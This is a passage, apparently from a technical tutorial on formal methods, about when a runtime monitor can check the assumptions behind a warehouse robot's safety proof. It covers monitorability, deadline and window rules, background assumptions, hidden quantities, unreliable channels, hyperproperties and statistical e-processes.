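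Philosophers of science use the same hierarchy to classify hypotheses by what an inquirer could learn about them. Kevin Kelly developed this approach in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Formal Learning Theory* mostly follows his book. In his terms, recurrence properties are refutable in the limit and persistence properties are verifiable in the limit. A property is decidable in the limit (checkable in the limit on both sides) exactly when it belongs to both classes. *Computational Epistemology* points out that inquiry can converge to the right answer even on some questions that evidence can neither verify nor refute.

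A monitor that waits longer before it outputs "violated" is more useful in practice. One such monitor for assumption 3 outputs "violated" only when the current wait is longer than every earlier one. If the operator stops answering for good, the last wait eventually exceeds all the others, and the monitor settles on "violated". If the operator always answers and there is a longest wait, it settles on "satisfied". Its verdict keeps changing forever only if new longest waits keep occurring. Suppose the operator answers at each step with probability 1/2, independently of the other steps. Over a million requests, this monitor wrongly outputs "violated" about 11 times, and about half of these errors occur in the first thousand requests.

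Whether a formula can be checked only in the limit may depend on the trace. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) gives the example "a happens first and b eventually follows, or c happens first and d happens again and again". After a, an observation of b confirms the formula. After c, no final verdict is possible, so the paper's monitor stops and frees its memory, which matters on a small robot such as the nuclear inspection rover in the paper's example. A monitor that may revise its verdict could then take over. Designers can find out in advance which kind of formula they have by using Spot, a software library that reports a formula's class in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy.

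### What two-sided checking adds

Staiger and Wagner showed in 1974 that if a finite automaton can express an assumption, and the assumption can be checked in the limit whether it holds or fails, then it is an obligation property. Obligation properties are the combinations of safety and co-safety properties with "and" and "or".

To see why, take a deterministic automaton that accepts or rejects a trace according to which states it visits infinitely often. Suppose it has two loops, each reachable from the other, and accepts a trace that repeats one loop forever but rejects a trace that repeats the other. We can defeat any monitor as we did for assumption 3, by staying in each loop until the monitor outputs the matching verdict and then switching. *An Effective Decision Procedure for Linear Arithmetic with Integer and Real Variables* uses alternating sequences of this kind in its proof.

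If the automaton has no such pair of loops, we can sort its states into groups whose members can all reach one another. All loops within a group lead to the same verdict, which the monitor outputs while the automaton is in that group. Once the automaton leaves a group, it can't return, so the verdict changes fewer times than there are groups. The final verdict depends only on which groups the automaton ever enters, and "the automaton eventually enters this group" is a co-safety property. *ω-Automata* (2016) gives the corresponding result that these automata, called *weak*, recognise exactly the Boolean combinations of finite-state co-safety properties.

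Manna and Pnueli state the result for all properties, but it can fail for properties that require unlimited counting. Suppose the robot waits n steps before it starts, and the assumption is that the number of later resets is odd and at most n. A monitor that counts the resets always ends up right, after at most n + 1 changes of verdict. But we can force any monitor that always ends up right to change its verdict n times, by sending n resets and waiting for the right verdict after each. If the assumption were a combination of m co-safety properties, m changes would always be enough, because each property goes from unconfirmed to confirmed at most once. Since n can exceed any m, the assumption is not a finite combination of co-safety properties.

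### Bounds that nobody has stated

Assumption 4 is the union of the assumptions "slip always stays below c" for all constants c. Each of these is always refutable, but their union never is. Gorostiaga and Sánchez illustrate this with the readings 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each finite maximum is eventually ruled out, but no prefix rules out every maximum, because the latest reading could repeat forever.

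Assumption 4 is a countable union of closed sets, which makes it a persistence property. A monitor can output "violated" whenever the slip passes a whole number of centimetres per second for the first time, and "satisfied" otherwise. If the slip is bounded, this happens only finitely often and the monitor settles on "satisfied". Using whole numbers matters because bounded readings such as 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on set a new record every time without reaching 1, so a monitor that reacted to every record would never settle. If the slip grows without limit, the monitor outputs "violated" infinitely often but may return to "satisfied" each time. Designers who worry about a false assumption would prefer a monitor that settles on "violated" when the assumption is false, even if it might not settle when the assumption is true.

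Any real sensor also has a maximum reading. If the slip sensor can't report more than 500 cm/s, every possible trace satisfies assumption 4 with c = 501. The assumption is then trivially true of the measured slip and doesn't limit how much the wheels actually slip.

### Long-run frequencies

A finite prefix of a run has no effect on a long-run frequency. A robot that loses its first million readings, which takes more than eleven days, still satisfies assumption 5 if it loses none after that. Ten years without a loss could also be followed by a permanent scanner failure, which would violate the assumption.

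The same applies to long-run averages. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) compares a system's maximum response time with its long-run average response time. A single response that takes more than 10 seconds refutes the assumption that the maximum is at most 10 seconds, but no finite prefix of a run can refute the assumption that the average is at most 10 seconds, or that it is at least 10 seconds. The average can even be infinite when every request gets a response, for example if each response takes much longer than all the earlier ones.

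Assumption 5 is harder to monitor than assumptions 3 and 4, because no monitor can settle correctly on even one side.

- Suppose a monitor settled on "violated" exactly when assumption 5 is false. We let every reading arrive until it outputs "satisfied", then drop readings until more than half of all readings so far are missing, and repeat. The share of losses exceeds 50% again and again, so the assumption is false, but the monitor keeps returning to "satisfied".
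- Suppose a monitor settled on "satisfied" exactly when assumption 5 is true. We drop 2% of readings until it outputs "violated", then 1.5%, then 1.25% and so on, staying at each rate long enough for the total share to follow. The share approaches 1%, so the assumption is true, but the monitor keeps returning to "violated".

Assumption 5 is on the third level of the Borel hierarchy because it requires that for *every* margin above 1% there is *some* moment after which the share *always* stays within that margin.

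Monitoring becomes easier if the share of losses approaches a fixed value other than 1%. A monitor that compares the share so far with 1% then eventually reaches the right verdict and keeps it. *Monitoring Event Frequencies* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Kragl, 2019) studies this situation for observations from a finite Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. The paper requires that every state be reachable from every other, which ensures that, with probability 1, each kind of event has a fixed long-run frequency.

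Ferrère and colleagues' monitors use only four counters, whereas exact tracking of the most common event takes roughly one counter for each kind of event. If the events are addresses in the internet's older address system, there are more than four billion kinds. The monitor divides the trace into ever longer pieces and counts only two kinds of event in each, its current candidate and a challenger from the input. If the candidate is not more frequent than the challenger, the challenger replaces it. Two counters count these events, and the other two track the length of the piece and the position in it. If there is a single most common event, the monitor eventually settles on it with probability 1. Four counters are also enough for any Boolean combination of linear inequalities between frequencies, such as "no error code is more than 100 times as common as another".

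These results don't cover a frequency that lies exactly on the threshold. Ferrère and colleagues note that if two events tie for most common, the lead changes infinitely often. The same problem arises in our warehouse if assumption 6 is true, because the scanner then loses each reading independently with a probability of exactly 1%. Assumption 5 holds with probability 1, but the share of lost readings keeps crossing 1% forever, so the monitor's verdict keeps changing too. With a threshold of 1.1%, the monitor would settle on "satisfied".

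The results also depend on the Markov chain, which is itself an assumption about probabilities. They give no time by which the monitor's verdict will be correct, so an operator can't safely act on the current one.

### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

Designers who want a verdict they can act on can replace the assumption with a stronger one that is always refutable. Instead of assumption 3, "the operator answers eventually", they can assume "the operator answers within D steps". Every trace that meets the deadline also satisfies assumption 3, so any proof from assumption 3 remains valid. But the new assumption can fail when the old one is true, and the monitor then raises a false alarm, meaning an alarm when the operator would still have answered.

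Suppose again that each step brings an answer with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A request is still open after D steps with probability 2⁻ᴰ. Over a million requests, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most

10⁶ × 2⁻ᴰ.

This chance is about 0.75% for D = 27 and 1.5% for D = 26, so 27 steps is the shortest deadline that keeps it below 1%. With the 3-step deadline of assumption 2, the same operator would miss one deadline in eight, and the designers should expect 125,000 alarms.

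In general, if each step brings an answer with probability p, and the designers accept a probability α of any false alarm over N requests, they need

D ≥ ln(N/α) / −ln(1 − p).

The deadline grows only logarithmically with the number of requests. For p = 1/2, doubling the number of requests adds one step. A slower operator needs a much longer deadline. With N and α as before, 8 steps are enough if p is 0.9, but 175 are needed if p is 0.1.

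The proof must then cover a delay of 27 steps. If the proof relied on a shorter, unstated deadline, the designers have to revise it. In the earlier example, the battery powers a waiting robot's warning light for 40 steps, so a 27-step deadline leaves 13 steps to spare. If the battery lasted only 20 steps, the deadline could be at most 20, and the chance of a false alarm over a million requests would be about 61%. The designers would then need a larger battery or a faster operator, or they would have to accept a higher risk of false alarms.

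Independence is doubtful, since an operator who goes to lunch will miss the deadline on every request in the meantime. However, these probabilities only predict how often the monitor will raise an alarm. The proof relies on the deadline, so a wrong estimate of p means more or fewer alarms than predicted but does not invalidate the proof.

For assumption 4, designers can replace "some constant" with a number, such as "slip stays below 20 cm/s". They can also prove the guarantee for several such bounds, each with its own top speed for the robot. When measurements rule out the 20 cm/s bound, the robot slows to the top speed in the proof for 40 cm/s. This works only until slip is so high that the robot can't stop within its scanner's range at any speed.

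### Replacing a long-run rate with a window

For lost readings, the natural replacement is a rule of the form "at most m losses in any k consecutive readings". Such a rule is always refutable, and unlike a statistical test of the loss rate, it gives a verdict that doesn't depend on any probabilities.

Consider at most 5 losses in any 100 readings. If assumption 6 is true, the number of losses in 100 readings has a binomial distribution with a mean of 1, and the probability of six or more is

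Σⱼ₌₆¹⁰⁰ C(100, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ ≈ 0.00053.

A million readings contain 10,000 separate blocks of 100, and the chance that none of these blocks has six or more losses is about 0.5%. The rule also covers windows that overlap two blocks, which raises the chance of a false alarm within twelve days above 99.5%.

A limit of nine losses per window gives fewer false alarms. The first window to exceed this limit must end with a lost reading, since otherwise the window one step earlier would already have exceeded it. The 99 readings before that loss must contain at least nine more losses, which has a probability of about 7.7 × 10⁻⁷. Each reading has a 0.01 probability of being lost, so the chance of a false alarm over a million readings is at most 10⁶ × 0.01 × 7.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

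But the proof must now allow for nine missing readings in a row, and so for ten seconds between readings, during which a person walking at 2 m/s covers 20 m. If the proof depends mainly on the length of these gaps, a short window is better. "At most 3 losses in any 4 readings" rules out four losses in a row, which have a probability of 10⁻⁸ at any given point. The chance of a false alarm over a million readings is then about 1%, and the longest gap is four seconds, or 8 m of walking.

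| Rule | True loss rate | Chance of a false alarm in a million readings | Longest gap between readings | Implies assumption 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 1% | almost 100% | 2 s | yes |
| At most 5 in 100 | 1% | above 99.5% | 6 s | no |
| At most 9 in 100 | 1% | below 0.8% | 10 s | no |
| At most 3 in 4 | 1% | about 1% | 4 s | no |
| At most 7 in 700 | 0.1% | below 1% | 8 s | yes |

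The last column shows a difference from deadlines. A robot that regularly loses 5 readings in every 100 obeys the second rule, but its long-run share of losses is 5%, which violates assumption 5. A proof from assumption 5 therefore doesn't carry over to this rule, so the designers have to check that the guarantee follows from the rule itself.

A window rule implies assumption 5 only if m/k is at most 1%. If the scanner really loses 1% of its readings, such a rule causes frequent alarms. For example, about 26% of blocks break the rule "at most 1 in 100". Longer windows don't help, because the number of losses in a window often exceeds its average. The designers need a scanner whose true loss rate is well below 1%. If the rate is 0.1%, they can use "at most 7 in 700".

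### Adding a background assumption

Designers can keep an assumption instead of replacing it, and give the monitor additional information about the environment. Let P be the assumption they want to monitor and B the additional information, called the *background assumption*. Henzinger and Saraç say that a prefix of a trace in B determines P under B if all its continuations in B satisfy P or all of them violate P. P is *monitorable under B* if every prefix of a trace in B can be extended to a finite prefix of a trace in B that determines P under B.

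The paper's main example is the property P, "every request eventually gets an answer", which is not monitorable on its own. The background assumption B is that if a second request follows a first with no answer in between, no answer ever comes again. (The formula printed in the paper needs an additional "next" operator to express this.) Any prefix that respects B can continue with two requests in a row, which refute P under B.

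Monitorability is again a weaker guarantee than designers need. If a single request goes unanswered forever and no second request follows, P is false but no prefix refutes it, even under B. This can happen with our warehouse robot, which sends no further request while one is open. The designers can ensure that every violation has a bad prefix under B by reprogramming the robot to repeat an unanswered request and the control room's software to close the channel when it receives the repetition.

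A prefix refutes P under B exactly when it has a continuation that satisfies B but none that satisfies both P and B. An alarm therefore means that P and B can't both be true, so it is evidence against P only to the extent that the designers trust B.

A deadline can also serve as a background assumption. Let B be "once a request has been open for 27 steps, no answer ever comes". Under B, assumption 3 is always refutable, and the monitor raises an alarm in the same situations as the monitor for a 27-step deadline. But if B is true, the alarm means that the operator has stopped answering for good. An answer at step 30 would refute B, and the monitor would have to withdraw its verdict on assumption 3. For the operator in the earlier calculation, the chance that B is refuted over a million requests is at most 0.75%.

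A background assumption can also describe the robot's own behaviour. For example, the assumption "nobody ever runs, or the robot is in supervised mode at some point" can never be refuted, because the robot could always enter supervised mode later. Gorostiaga and Sánchez show that a formula of this form becomes a safety property if we assume that the second condition, once false, stays false. If the software never switches the robot from another mode into supervised mode, then a robot that starts in another mode will never be supervised, and the first person to run refutes the assumption.

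### Background assumptions that always exist

Every property P is a safety property under some background assumption. Henzinger and Saraç also construct an assumption under which P is a co-safety property and another under which it is monitorable. Each assumption excludes the traces that would otherwise prevent P from being safety, co-safety or monitorable, respectively.

| What P becomes | Traces that the background assumption leaves out | Kind of background assumption | Result for □◇a |
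|---|---|---|---|
| Safety property | violating traces with no bad prefix | liveness | □◇a itself |
| Co-safety property | satisfying traces with no good prefix | liveness | all traces that violate □◇a |
| Monitorable | traces with an ugly prefix, and limits of such traces | co-safety | no traces at all |

The constructions can be informative, as with the earlier formula (docked ∨ □◇signal) ∧ ○clear. It holds when either the robot starts on its dock or the signal always comes back, and the second observation shows a clear aisle. Its ugly prefixes are those in which the robot starts away from its dock and then observes a clear aisle. The construction makes the formula monitorable by adding the background assumption that the robot starts on its dock or the second observation does not show a clear aisle. The designers can guarantee this assumption by always starting the robot on its dock, and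 the second observation then determines whether the formula is true.

The constructions return nothing useful for □◇a. To make it a co-safety property, we would have to assume that it is false, and to make it monitorable, we would have to assume that no trace is possible. The construction for safety returns □◇a itself, as it did for assumption 3. It returns P unchanged for every never-refutable P, because no violation of such a P has a bad prefix.

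Even when the constructions for safety and co-safety return something else, it is a liveness property, which no prefix can refute. The designers then have a monitor for P, but its verdicts depend on another assumption that nobody can check by observing the robot. This may be acceptable if the new assumption is much more credible than P, as the assumption that time progresses is, but otherwise the designers gain little.

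The construction for monitorability returns a co-safety property, which a prefix can confirm. But if P can never be refuted on its own, a co-safety background assumption B cannot make it refutable. Any prefix of a trace in B has an extension that confirms B, after which every continuation satisfies B. Since P has no bad prefixes, at least one of these continuations also satisfies P, so the original prefix does not refute P under B.

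In one of Henzinger and Saraç's examples, the property is "every request eventually gets an answer, or a request comes before the first answer; and a reboot eventually comes". Their construction returns the background assumption that a request comes before the first answer. Under that assumption, the monitor only has to check whether a reboot eventually comes. This is monitorable, but an observation can only confirm it, not refute it.

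### When a stronger background assumption does harm

Stronger background assumptions can help a monitor by leaving fewer continuations to consider, but they can also rule out the observations that would have led to a verdict. We have seen that "nobody runs, and the signal eventually stays on for good" stops being monitorable once "nobody runs" becomes a background assumption.

A property can be monitorable under each of two background assumptions but not under their conjunction. Suppose the property is "nobody runs, no forklift enters the aisle, and the signal eventually stays on for good". If the monitor assumes that nobody runs, it can still detect a violation when a forklift enters, and if it assumes instead that no forklift enters, it can still detect one when somebody runs. If it assumes both, the property depends only on whether the signal eventually stays on for good, which no finite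 prefix can confirm or refute. Henzinger and Saraç use an example with the same structure to show this.

This can happen when one team adopts another team's assumptions as background. Each assumption seems safe, but nobody then checks for runners or forklifts. Designers can avoid this by giving every refutable background assumption its own monitor.

Checking an assumption with a separate monitor can also reduce the memory that the property's own monitor needs. Henzinger and Saraç construct safety properties that require k counters, but only k − ℓ if another monitor uses ℓ counters to check a suitable background assumption. For example, suppose that at every point the robot must have loaded no more shelves than customers have ordered, and delivered no more than it has loaded. A single monitor needs two counters, one for each difference. If a monitor at the loading bay already checks loaded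 shelves against orders, the robot's monitor needs only one.

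## Allowing for what one observed run does not show

Two of the warehouse assumptions concern things that never appear in the robot's trace. Assumption 7 is that the floor friction is at least 0.4, and assumption 8 is that people would have walked the same way if the robot had taken another route. Lost or inaccurate readings cause a related problem even for quantities the robot does measure.

### Hidden quantities

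To deal with hidden quantities, we imagine a *full trace* that records them next to the observations. The *projection* of a full trace leaves them out and keeps only what the monitor receives. If A is an assumption about full traces, let obs(A) be the set of observation sequences that traces in A can produce. A finite series of observations u refutes A exactly when

no trace in A has a projection that begins with u.

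In other words, u is a bad prefix of obs(A).

Suppose the full trace records the friction under the wheels at every step. "Friction is always at least 0.4" is then a safety property, because a single step at 0.3 refutes it. But the monitor can't read the friction, and as long as the robot brakes gently, the assumption can be false without any observation refuting it.

Hiding a quantity can only remove refutations. If the observations u refute A, then every full prefix that produces them is a bad prefix of A. An assumption that can never be refuted with full information therefore can't be refuted when some quantities are hidden.

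Besides applying the earlier test to obs(A), the designers have to check that no trace violating A has the same projection as a trace satisfying it. The test may show that obs(A) is always refutable, which means that a monitor detects every observation sequence that A rules out. But the monitor cannot detect a violation if a satisfying trace has the same projection.

If the hidden quantities can take only finitely many values at each step, the projection of a safety property is also a safety property. Suppose an infinite observation sequence w has no bad prefix of obs(A). Then for every n, some series of hidden values fits the first n observations without creating a bad prefix of A. These series form a tree in which each series branches into its one-step extensions. The tree is infinite, but each series has only finitely many one-step extensions, so the tree has an infinite branch by Kőnig's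 lemma. Together with w, this branch forms a full trace without a bad prefix of A. Since A is a safety property, the trace is in A, and so w is in obs(A).

The argument can fail if a hidden quantity has no upper limit. Suppose a lamp runs on a hidden charge, which can be any whole number. Each step of light uses one unit, the lamp can't light without charge, and nothing recharges it. Anyone who could read the charge would notice a breach of these rules within a step, so the rules form a safety property. Their projection requires only that the lamp be lit for finitely many steps. No prefix can refute that, because the lamp may have started with more charge. The unstated constant in assumption 4 is a hidden quantity of this kind.

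### Errors that show late or never

Bollig describes four small systems in which an error may happen once, at any time, and the observer can't see the error itself. We can picture each system as a machine with an indicator lamp that stays green as long as there is no error.

| System | What the lamp does if there is an error | Does the observer find out? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | stays green for that step and the next, then is red for ever | yes | two steps |
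| Silent | stays green for ever | no | – |
| Flickering | is dark at the step of the error, then green for ever | yes | none |
| Slow | stays green for some finite time, then is red for ever | yes | no upper limit |

A system is *diagnosable* if the observer eventually knows about every error that happens. The observer knows about an error when every run of the system that fits the observations contains one. All the systems except the silent one are diagnosable.

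A monitor for the flickering system needs a clock to detect a step at which no signal arrives, just as it needs one for an operator who never answers.

The slow system is diagnosable only because its model says that the red lamp eventually comes on after an error, which no prefix can refute. If the lamp could also stay green for ever, some errors would look exactly like normal operation. If a finite-state model contains no such "eventually" and is diagnosable, there is always a limit on the delay. A program can check whether such a model is diagnosable by running two copies side by side on the same observations, one with an error and one without. If the copies can continue together after the error for more steps than there are pairs of states, some pair repeats, so they can repeat that loop for ever and the error is not diagnosable. Otherwise, the number of pairs limits the delay.

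In computer security, the silent system's behaviour is often desirable. It is called *opacity*, which means that an observer can never find out that a secret event has happened. For the same reason, a warehouse that blurs its camera images to protect privacy may no longer be able to refute some assumptions about the workers.

### Stopping distances and floor friction

At speed v and friction μ, the robot's shortest possible stopping distance is

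d = v² / (2μg),

where g is 9.81 m/s². At 2 m/s and a friction of 0.4, this is 51 cm.

If the robot stops from 2 m/s within 51 cm, the friction during that stop was at least 0.4, because brakes can't slow the robot faster than the floor's grip allows. A longer stop could mean that the floor is slippery, the brakes are worn or the robot braked gently. Stopping in one metre requires a friction of only about 0.2, so such a stop is compatible with any higher value. To learn anything from long stops, the designers need a background assumption, for example that an emergency stop always uses all the grip the floor offers. If an emergency stop from 2 m/s then takes more than 51 cm, assumption 7 and the background assumption can't both be true.

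Sensor errors create a band of stopping distances that allow no verdict. The table assumes a measured speed of 2 m/s.

| Largest error in speed | Largest error in distance | Friction was at least 0.4 | No verdict | "At least 0.4" refuted | One stop always refutes if friction is below about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | up to 51 cm | – | above 51 cm | 0.40 |
| 0 | 3 cm | up to 48 cm | 48 to 54 cm | above 54 cm | 0.36 |
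| 0.1 m/s | 3 cm | up to 43 cm | 43 to 59 cm | above 59 cm | 0.30 |

In the last row, the monitor has to allow for a true speed of 2.1 m/s, at which a robot on a good floor needs 56 cm to stop, and for 3 cm of error in the measured distance. A good floor could therefore give a measured distance of up to 59 cm. If the true speed is 1.9 m/s instead, a floor with friction 0.33 also gives at most 59 cm. If the speedometer always read 0.1 m/s too high, the monitor would therefore never detect this floor, however often the robot stopped.

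A robot that never makes an emergency stop produces no evidence against assumption 7. The designers can make it perform one in an empty aisle every morning. Such a test could refute the assumption but can't confirm it, since somebody could spill water on the floor an hour later.

### Belief states and the out-of-model verdict

For larger models, a program has to work out which observations are possible. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) describes a monitor that does this for finite-state models with hidden parts. The monitor can handle incomplete observations, which may give the value of one variable but not another, or show only that a step has passed.

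The monitor keeps two sets of states, called *belief states*. One contains the states that the model could be in now if the monitored property is true of the whole run, and the other contains those it could be in if the property is false. After each observation, the monitor

1. replaces each set with the states that the model can reach from it in one step;
2. removes the states that don't fit the observation;
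3. removes the states from which the model has no permitted infinite continuation.

The verdict depends on which sets are empty.

| States left if the property is true | States left if it is false | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| some | some | ? |
| some | none | true |
| none | some | false |
| none | none | out-of-model |

An out-of-model verdict means that the model is wrong, whatever property is being monitored. If the designers give the monitor a trivial property that every trace satisfies, the only possible verdicts are "true" and out-of-model. As Cimatti and colleagues point out, the monitor then checks only whether the observations fit the model. This is the most direct way to monitor a world model. A "true" verdict means only that the trivial property holds, and an out-of-model verdict means that at least one of the model's assumptions is false, without identifying which.

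The other verdicts are only as reliable as the model. Suppose the property is "no emergency stop ever happens" and the model allows at most one such stop. At the first stop, the monitor outputs "false". If the operators then reset it to evaluate the property only from that point on, it outputs "true", because the model rules out a second stop. If a second stop does happen, the verdict changes to out-of-model, and the operators learn that the "true" was wrong. A monitor restarted from scratch would have no record of the first stop, so it could not detect that the second contradicts the model.

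Cimatti and colleagues tested their method on 55 common temporal-logic patterns, assuming that a certain condition becomes true at most twice. The assumption made eight unmonitorable patterns monitorable, including the rule that every request eventually gets an answer. That rule becomes monitorable because a request made after the two permitted answers are over can't get one. Fifteen of the monitors gave earlier verdicts on some traces.

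They also modelled a bottling line with a hidden fault that makes filling fail. The requirement is that every bottle at the last position contains both ingredients. In one trace, the fault happened at step 4. The monitor with the model reported a violation at step 6, because the model implied that the bottle would stay unfilled. The monitor without the model reported it only at step 10, when the bottle had reached the last position.

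In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) extend the method to real time and uncertain time stamps. They prove that more precise observations never make a verdict less specific, so better sensors can reduce the cases left without a verdict but never add to them. A "true" or "false" verdict can later change only to "out-of-model".

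Two uncertain observations can together reveal a fault even when each alone is consistent with a healthy system. In one of the paper's examples, a station on a conveyor belt takes 8 to 10 time units for a job if it is healthy and 7 to 9 if it is faulty. Suppose a job starts at time 1 and stops between 8 and 10. A healthy station could have done this if the job stopped at 9 or later. The next job starts between 10 and 12 and stops between 16 and 18, which a healthy station could also manage if the job ran from exactly 10 to exactly 18. But if the first job stopped at 9 or later, the belt could not have brought the next item before time 11, so a healthy station would have needed until at least 19. In 93 of 1,000 simulated runs of a faulty belt, with an uncertainty of 2 time units in every time stamp, the monitor found the fault after only two events.

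In another experiment, a sequence of ten events had to finish within 675 time units, and the model allowed 50 to 100 units between consecutive events. The monitor reached a verdict before the last event in 522 of 1,000 runs with the model, and in 33 without it. Hidden events slow the monitor because the sets of possible states grow, but even with 5,000 hidden events in a row, no response took longer than 32 milliseconds.

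### Lost, reordered and corrupted observations

A remote monitor may also receive observations in the wrong order or not at all. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) mentions a Mars rover whose data arrive out of order, with some low-priority messages delayed by days. The paper calls a verdict *trustworthy* for a type of disturbance if the original observations lead to that verdict whenever the received observations do.

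For assumption 1, that no measured speed exceeds 2 m/s, the verdict "false" is trustworthy if the channel only loses, reorders or repeats readings, because a reading of 2.3 m/s can arrive only if the scanner sent it. The verdict "?" is not trustworthy if readings can get lost, since a lost reading may have exceeded 2 m/s. For assumption 2, that the operator answers within three steps, even "false" is not trustworthy, because a lost answer, an answer that swaps places with the next observation, or a repeated "quiet" before the answer can each cause a false alarm. Numbering the observations helps, because the monitor can then recognise a gap and update its belief states with an observation that records only that a step has passed.

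Corruption is worse, because a corrupt reading can make the monitor reject a true assumption. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) prove in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* that if up to l readings may be corrupt, a monitor must receive an event k + l times to be sure it happened k times. So if up to three speed readings may be corrupt, the monitor needs four readings above 2 m/s to refute assumption 1.

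Without such a limit on errors, the monitor cannot refute any assumption. Ferguson and colleagues show that enough losses, repetitions and corruptions can turn any non-empty finite sequence of observations into any other, so the received sequence gives no information about the original. The limit is one more assumption about a hidden quantity, and it belongs on the designers' list.

A second channel can help even if it is also unreliable. Suppose the first channel may swap one pair of neighbouring readings and the second may corrupt one reading. If both deliver the same three distinct readings, the first two must be correct. A swap among the three would have put two readings in the wrong place, and the second channel could not have matched that by corrupting only one. The third reading remains uncertain because the first channel may have swapped it with the fourth, and the second may have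 corrupted it to the same value.

### Assumptions about several runs

A hyperproperty is a condition on all of a system's runs taken together, so monitoring one requires a finite prefix from each of several runs. These prefixes refute the hyperproperty if it must be false however those runs continue and whatever other runs the system produces. The number of runs needed depends on the form of the condition.

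| Form | Example | Runs needed for a refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Every run … | In every run, nobody runs | one |
| Any two runs … | Two runs with the same commands give the same readings | two |
| Any three runs … | Of any three runs, at least two use the same door code | three |
| For every run there is another … | Whatever people do on one route, they also do in some run on the other | no number is enough |
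| For any two runs there is a third … | Any pattern of losses can occur with any forklift traffic | no number is enough |

The second row is *determinism*. Two runs with the same commands but different readings refute it permanently, because later runs can't remove them from the set. A single run can't refute it, because a system with only one run is deterministic.

Observed runs can't refute a condition of the form "for every run there is another", because the missing run could still come. They can't confirm it either, because the next run may lack a counterpart. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, explain that such conditions are in general not monitorable unless we know more about the system. The Safeguarded AI programme partly funded their work.

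Independence has the form shown in the last row if it concerns only what *can* happen. Assumption 6 is about probabilities, so it requires statistical tests.

Assumption 8 could mean several things. If it means that people walk the same way in any two runs, two runs can refute it. But people's paths differ from one morning to the next even when the robot takes the same route, so under this reading the assumption is false for reasons unrelated to the robot. If it means that the same paths are *possible* whichever route the robot takes, it has the form in the fourth row, and no number of runs can refute it.

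The designers probably mean that on this particular morning, the same people would have walked the same way if the robot had gone left instead of right. No number of observed runs can refute this either, because any record is consistent with people who would have walked the same way whatever route the robot took. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume a limit on how strongly people react to a change of plan, and this assumption has the same problem if it compares two plans for the same morning.

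One deployment produces only one trace. Designers can cut it into days and treat each day as a run. This assumes that nothing important carries over from one day to the next, but a worker whom the robot startled on Monday may keep away from it on Tuesday. A fleet of robots produces several traces, but comparing them requires the assumption that the warehouses are alike.

### Restarting, simulating and randomising

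For a program, we can often produce the missing runs. In one technique from computer security, we run the program a second time with the same public inputs but default values for the secret ones. If the public outputs differ, the program is leaking secrets. Chalupa and colleagues call any function that produces additional runs for the monitor a *generator*.

They tested the idea with a simulated robot on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot must pass through a given sequence of areas on its way to a secret target, and an observer sees only which area it is in. The target stays secret only if any two runs with the same required sequence look the same. A monitor that only watched often needed hundreds of runs to find a violation, and it never found one when the required sequence was longer than nine areas, because matching runs became too rare. When a generator sampled more runs with the same input, one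 or two observed runs were usually enough.

Generated runs can also refute a condition of the form "for every run there is another", but only if the generator covers every run that the real system could produce. Otherwise, a run that seems missing may be one the generator left out. To refute "any two runs agree", the generated runs only need to be ones that the real system could produce. In an experiment with 30 small programs, a monitor that used only 200 observed runs per program wrongly reported violations for several of them. A tool that searched the program code for the missing runs corrected these verdicts.

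These methods don't work so well for people. We can put the robot back at its starting point, but the people in the aisles will remember the first run. We can also simulate the people, but the simulator's designers must first decide whether they react to the robot. If the simulated people ignore the robot, they will always walk the same way when it takes the other route. If they react to it, the designers have already given up assumption 8.

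Randomising the robot's route is more useful, because the result of a coin toss has nothing to do with how busy the aisles are or who is working that day. If people's paths differ systematically depending on which route the robot takes, that is evidence that they react to the robot. The evidence is only statistical, because a difference between any finite number of runs could be due to chance.

It may be easier to do without assumption 8. A proof that allows people any movement up to 2 m/s makes the robot more cautious, but it covers every way they might react to the robot within that limit. It needs assumption 1, which a monitor can check on a single trace, instead of assumption 8.

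## Testing assumptions about probabilities

Assumption 6 is that the warehouse robot's range readings go missing independently, each with probability 0.01. No finite record contradicts it outright, because every finite pattern of losses is possible under it. In general, a finite record contradicts an assumption about probabilities only if every distribution the assumption allows gives that record probability zero.

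Suppose the designers also assumed that the scanner never loses two readings in a row. Two consecutive losses would refute this assumption, but only because the designers had declared that event impossible. Logic can refute only the list of impossible events, which is a safety property. Changing 0.01 to 0.5 in assumption 6 would not change how a strict monitor behaves. Genin and Kelly (2017) note in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* that random samples are often logically compatible with every probability distribution.

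Engineers still test assumptions about probabilities. Li and colleagues count "no distribution shift" as falsifiable because statistical tests for a shift exist. A test can *reject* an assumption without proving it false, and the designers choose a limit α on the chance that the test rejects a true assumption.

### Rejection with a limited risk of error

The limit has to cover the whole run. Suppose a monitor tests assumption 6 every evening on that day's readings, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the assumption is true, the chance of at least one false alarm within 60 days is about 95%. We therefore require that the probability of the monitor *ever* rejecting a true assumption be at most α.

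An *e-process* makes this possible. It is a score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and depends only on the observations so far. If the assumption holds, the expected score must be at most 1 whenever we stop, even if we choose when to stop by looking at the observations. The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with one euro and bets against the assumption, at odds that give no expected profit if the assumption is true. The monitor rejects the assumption when the score first reaches 1/α.

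*Ville's inequality* bounds the probability of rejecting a true assumption by α. To see why, suppose we stop when the score reaches 1/α. The expected score is then at least 1/α times the probability of ever reaching 1/α. Since the expected score is at most 1, that probability is at most α.

### One failure per million hours

Suppose the designers assume that the robot's brakes fail at most once per million hours on average, and that failures occur independently of each other. In truth the brakes fail once per 10,000 hours. A *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the record is at these two rates. After N failures in t hours, it is

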